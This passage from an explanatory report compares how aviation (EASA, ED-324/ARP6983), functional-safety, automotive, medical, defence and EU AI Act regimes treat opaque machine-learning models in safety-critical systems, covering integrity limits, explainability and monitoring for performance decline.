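Applicants also have to prepare for domain shift. Before approval, they set target values, alert thresholds and evaluation periods to check that their design assumptions still hold. The organisation then analyses in-service data for signs of declining performance and corrects the problems it finds.

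In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, calls systems unsuitable for safety-critical aviation if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. This position is stricter than EASA's guidance, which would allow some such systems with added protection.

### The limit on integrity levels

Aviation standards grade aircraft components from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor). In its 2024 paper, EASA states that it will initially accept only applications whose learned component contains nothing at level A or B. In air traffic management, it excludes the top two software levels.

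EASA set this limit because it has little experience of the guidance in operation, and because there is not yet an agreed way to show compliance with some demanding objectives at the highest levels. It is stricter about unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data, and initially accepts it only at level D or the equivalent. Applicants also cannot avoid the limit by assigning lower levels to separate parts inside the learned component. EASA plans to revisit the limit as it gains experience.

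Technical evidence supports a limit at about this point. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have shown that some learned systems, including one that reads runway signs, can fit conventional assurance processes up to level C. Standard verification methods are not sufficient above that level.

Two later documents could change the limit. EASA published the first, a rule proposal called NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It covers Levels 1 and 2 and translates the EU AI Act's requirements into specifications for aviation. Halldale quotes EASA as confirming that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system can be. The proposal also bars safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service, so developers must retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

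120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone website, reports that the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. That would keep learned models out of level A. The proposal may allow them at level B, which would be a looser limit than in 2024. The article lists assurance levels from AL2 to AL6, and AL2 was equivalent to level B on EASA's 2024 scale. But that scale had only five levels, so the numbers may no longer correspond.

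The second document is Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA released on 3 June 2026. It adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes a new allowance under which a system that makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance requirement one level lower, unless its failure would be catastrophic. The post also mentions strict limits on how critical a function can be if it uses a ready-made model, such as a large language model. Neither EASA's announcement nor the blog post makes clear whether Issue 03 still excludes both level A and level B.

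Neither the rule proposal nor Issue 03 is in force. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments on the rule proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Consultation on Issue 03 ended on 12 August.

### The joint aviation standard

Regulators often leave technical detail to industry standards. For machine learning in aviation, the main one will be ED-324/ARP6983, which the European standards body EUROCAE is writing with SAE, a US-based engineering society. The standard sets out a development process for learned components. If regulators recognise it, applicants could use it to show compliance.

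The standard was still a draft in early December 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target publication date of 31 December and lists a working group meeting on 7 December. Even if the group publishes on time, applicants will still need supporting information, worked use cases and an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require, all of which are due in June 2027.

Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier project that used the draft standard's learning assurance objectives to organise a certification argument for an ACAS Xu system. That system combined neural networks with a table of corrections, so it is a favourable rather than typical test case for the standard.

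### General functional safety

IEC 61508 is the basic standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, with integrity levels from 1 to 4. Its 2010 edition barely covers AI, but recommends against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, gives more detailed guidance but sets no requirements.

The report classifies AI by technology and by use. Engineers can assure Class I technology with existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that give the properties they need. They cannot identify sufficient methods for Class III.

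| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but cannot make such decisions, as in diagnostics |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the system, with or without automatic decisions |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Separated so well that it cannot affect the safety function |

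SMIRK's pedestrian detector would be at usage level A1, because its output can trigger the brakes. Its technology would be Class II at best. Developers could make a system easier to assure by changing its technology or how it is used, for example by putting a learned planner behind a reliable monitor. The report discusses such monitors, redundancy and diverse components. A draft technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this advice into requirements, with separate parts for guidance and examples.

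### Road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification rather than a full international standard, and does not bind carmakers by itself. It supplements ISO 26262, which deals with faults in electronic systems, and ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera system that cannot recognise an unusual pedestrian. Developers who follow it must derive safety requirements for the AI system, manage the data throughout its life, analyse the causes of errors and build an assurance argument. They must also plan how to monitor the system on the road and respond to what they find. The specification counts explainability among the safety-related properties but does not exclude opaque models from any function.

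### Medical devices

US law requires the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review many medical devices before sale, and the agency publishes guidance on the evidence it recommends. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the model and its data, report performance for relevant groups of patients, tell users about the model's limits and plan how to detect a decline in performance after release. It does not require anyone to be able to follow the model's reasoning, so its position is close to that of people who rely on measured performance.

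The agency also lets manufacturers seek approval for updates in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which states the intended changes, how it will test each one and the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan does not show which other behaviours an update has altered, so its value depends on how thorough the agreed tests are.

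Whether clinicians can see the reasons for an output can affect whether the FDA regulates the software. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images. An opaque model can still reach patients, but it may need an FDA review that a more transparent one would avoid.

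### Defence

MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, becomes binding when a contract requires it. The table shows how much analysis the standard requires for the most severe accidents, depending on how much control the software has. All three cases also need in-depth safety testing.

| Software that could contribute to a catastrophe | What engineers must analyse |
|---|---|
| Controls the hazard, whether or not independent safeguards have time to intervene | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
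| Issues commands that a person or another system has to complete, with redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition | Requirements, architecture and design |
| Gives a person information for a decision, but the person does not have to act on it to avoid an accident | Requirements and architecture |

The table shows why Nagy and colleagues recommended giving learned functions less control. Developers probably cannot complete the required code analysis for a neural network, and adding a safeguard that has time to intervene does not by itself remove that requirement. The function must also be unable to act alone, as in the last two rows.

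The standard does not prohibit software that fails to meet its requirements. If engineers skip work required for software in the top class, the program has to treat the risk as high, and a senior official has to decide whether to accept it. An opaque model can therefore enter service if that official accepts the uncertainty.

The standard dates from 2012 and was not designed for learned models. Nagy and colleagues' proposals for applying it to such models are advisory, as is the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper for European forces. The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons, however, binds the department. It requires a weapon to be tested again if machine learning changes how the weapon operates. It also calls for technologies that the relevant personnel can audit and explain.

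### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding and entered into force in August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output and use it properly. The systems must also come with instructions that describe their accuracy, their limits and the circumstances that could make them unsafe. Article 13 does not ban opaque models, because a model that nobody fully understands can still come with good instructions and a useful explanation.

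Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The Act lets developers achieve robustness partly by containing failures, through backups and fail-safe plans. Other articles require human oversight and a plan for collecting and analysing performance data after sale.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a draft from March, was part of negotiations to amend the Act and the main EU regulation on aviation safety. In May, negotiators agreed to delay the duties until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as safety components in electricity supply, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Some other new rules took effect on 2 December 2026, according to THEMIS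 5.0's *Europe's AI Rules Are Changing Again* (2026).

The Act requires the EU to take these duties into account when it writes rules for aircraft and cars, but does not apply them to those sectors directly. EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 because of this requirement. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Force | Is explanation required? | Is monitoring for shift required? | Is any use excluded? |
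|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's 2024 paper | Guidance, applied through special conditions | Yes, suited to the audience | Yes | Levels A and B, initially |
| NPA 2025-07 | Draft rules | Yes | Yes | Catastrophic failures (reported) and learning in service |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Advice | No, but discussed | No, but discussed | No, but Class III lacks sufficient methods |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | No particular method | Yes | No |
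| FDA guidance | Advice on meeting binding law | Information for users, but not the model's reasoning | Recommended | No |
| MIL-STD-882E | Standard, binding by contract | No, but the top class needs code analysis | Only general tracking of hazards | No, but an official must accept the risk |
| EU AI Act | Binding law, with high-risk duties still to apply | Enough to interpret the output | Yes, through monitoring after sale | None because of opacity alone |
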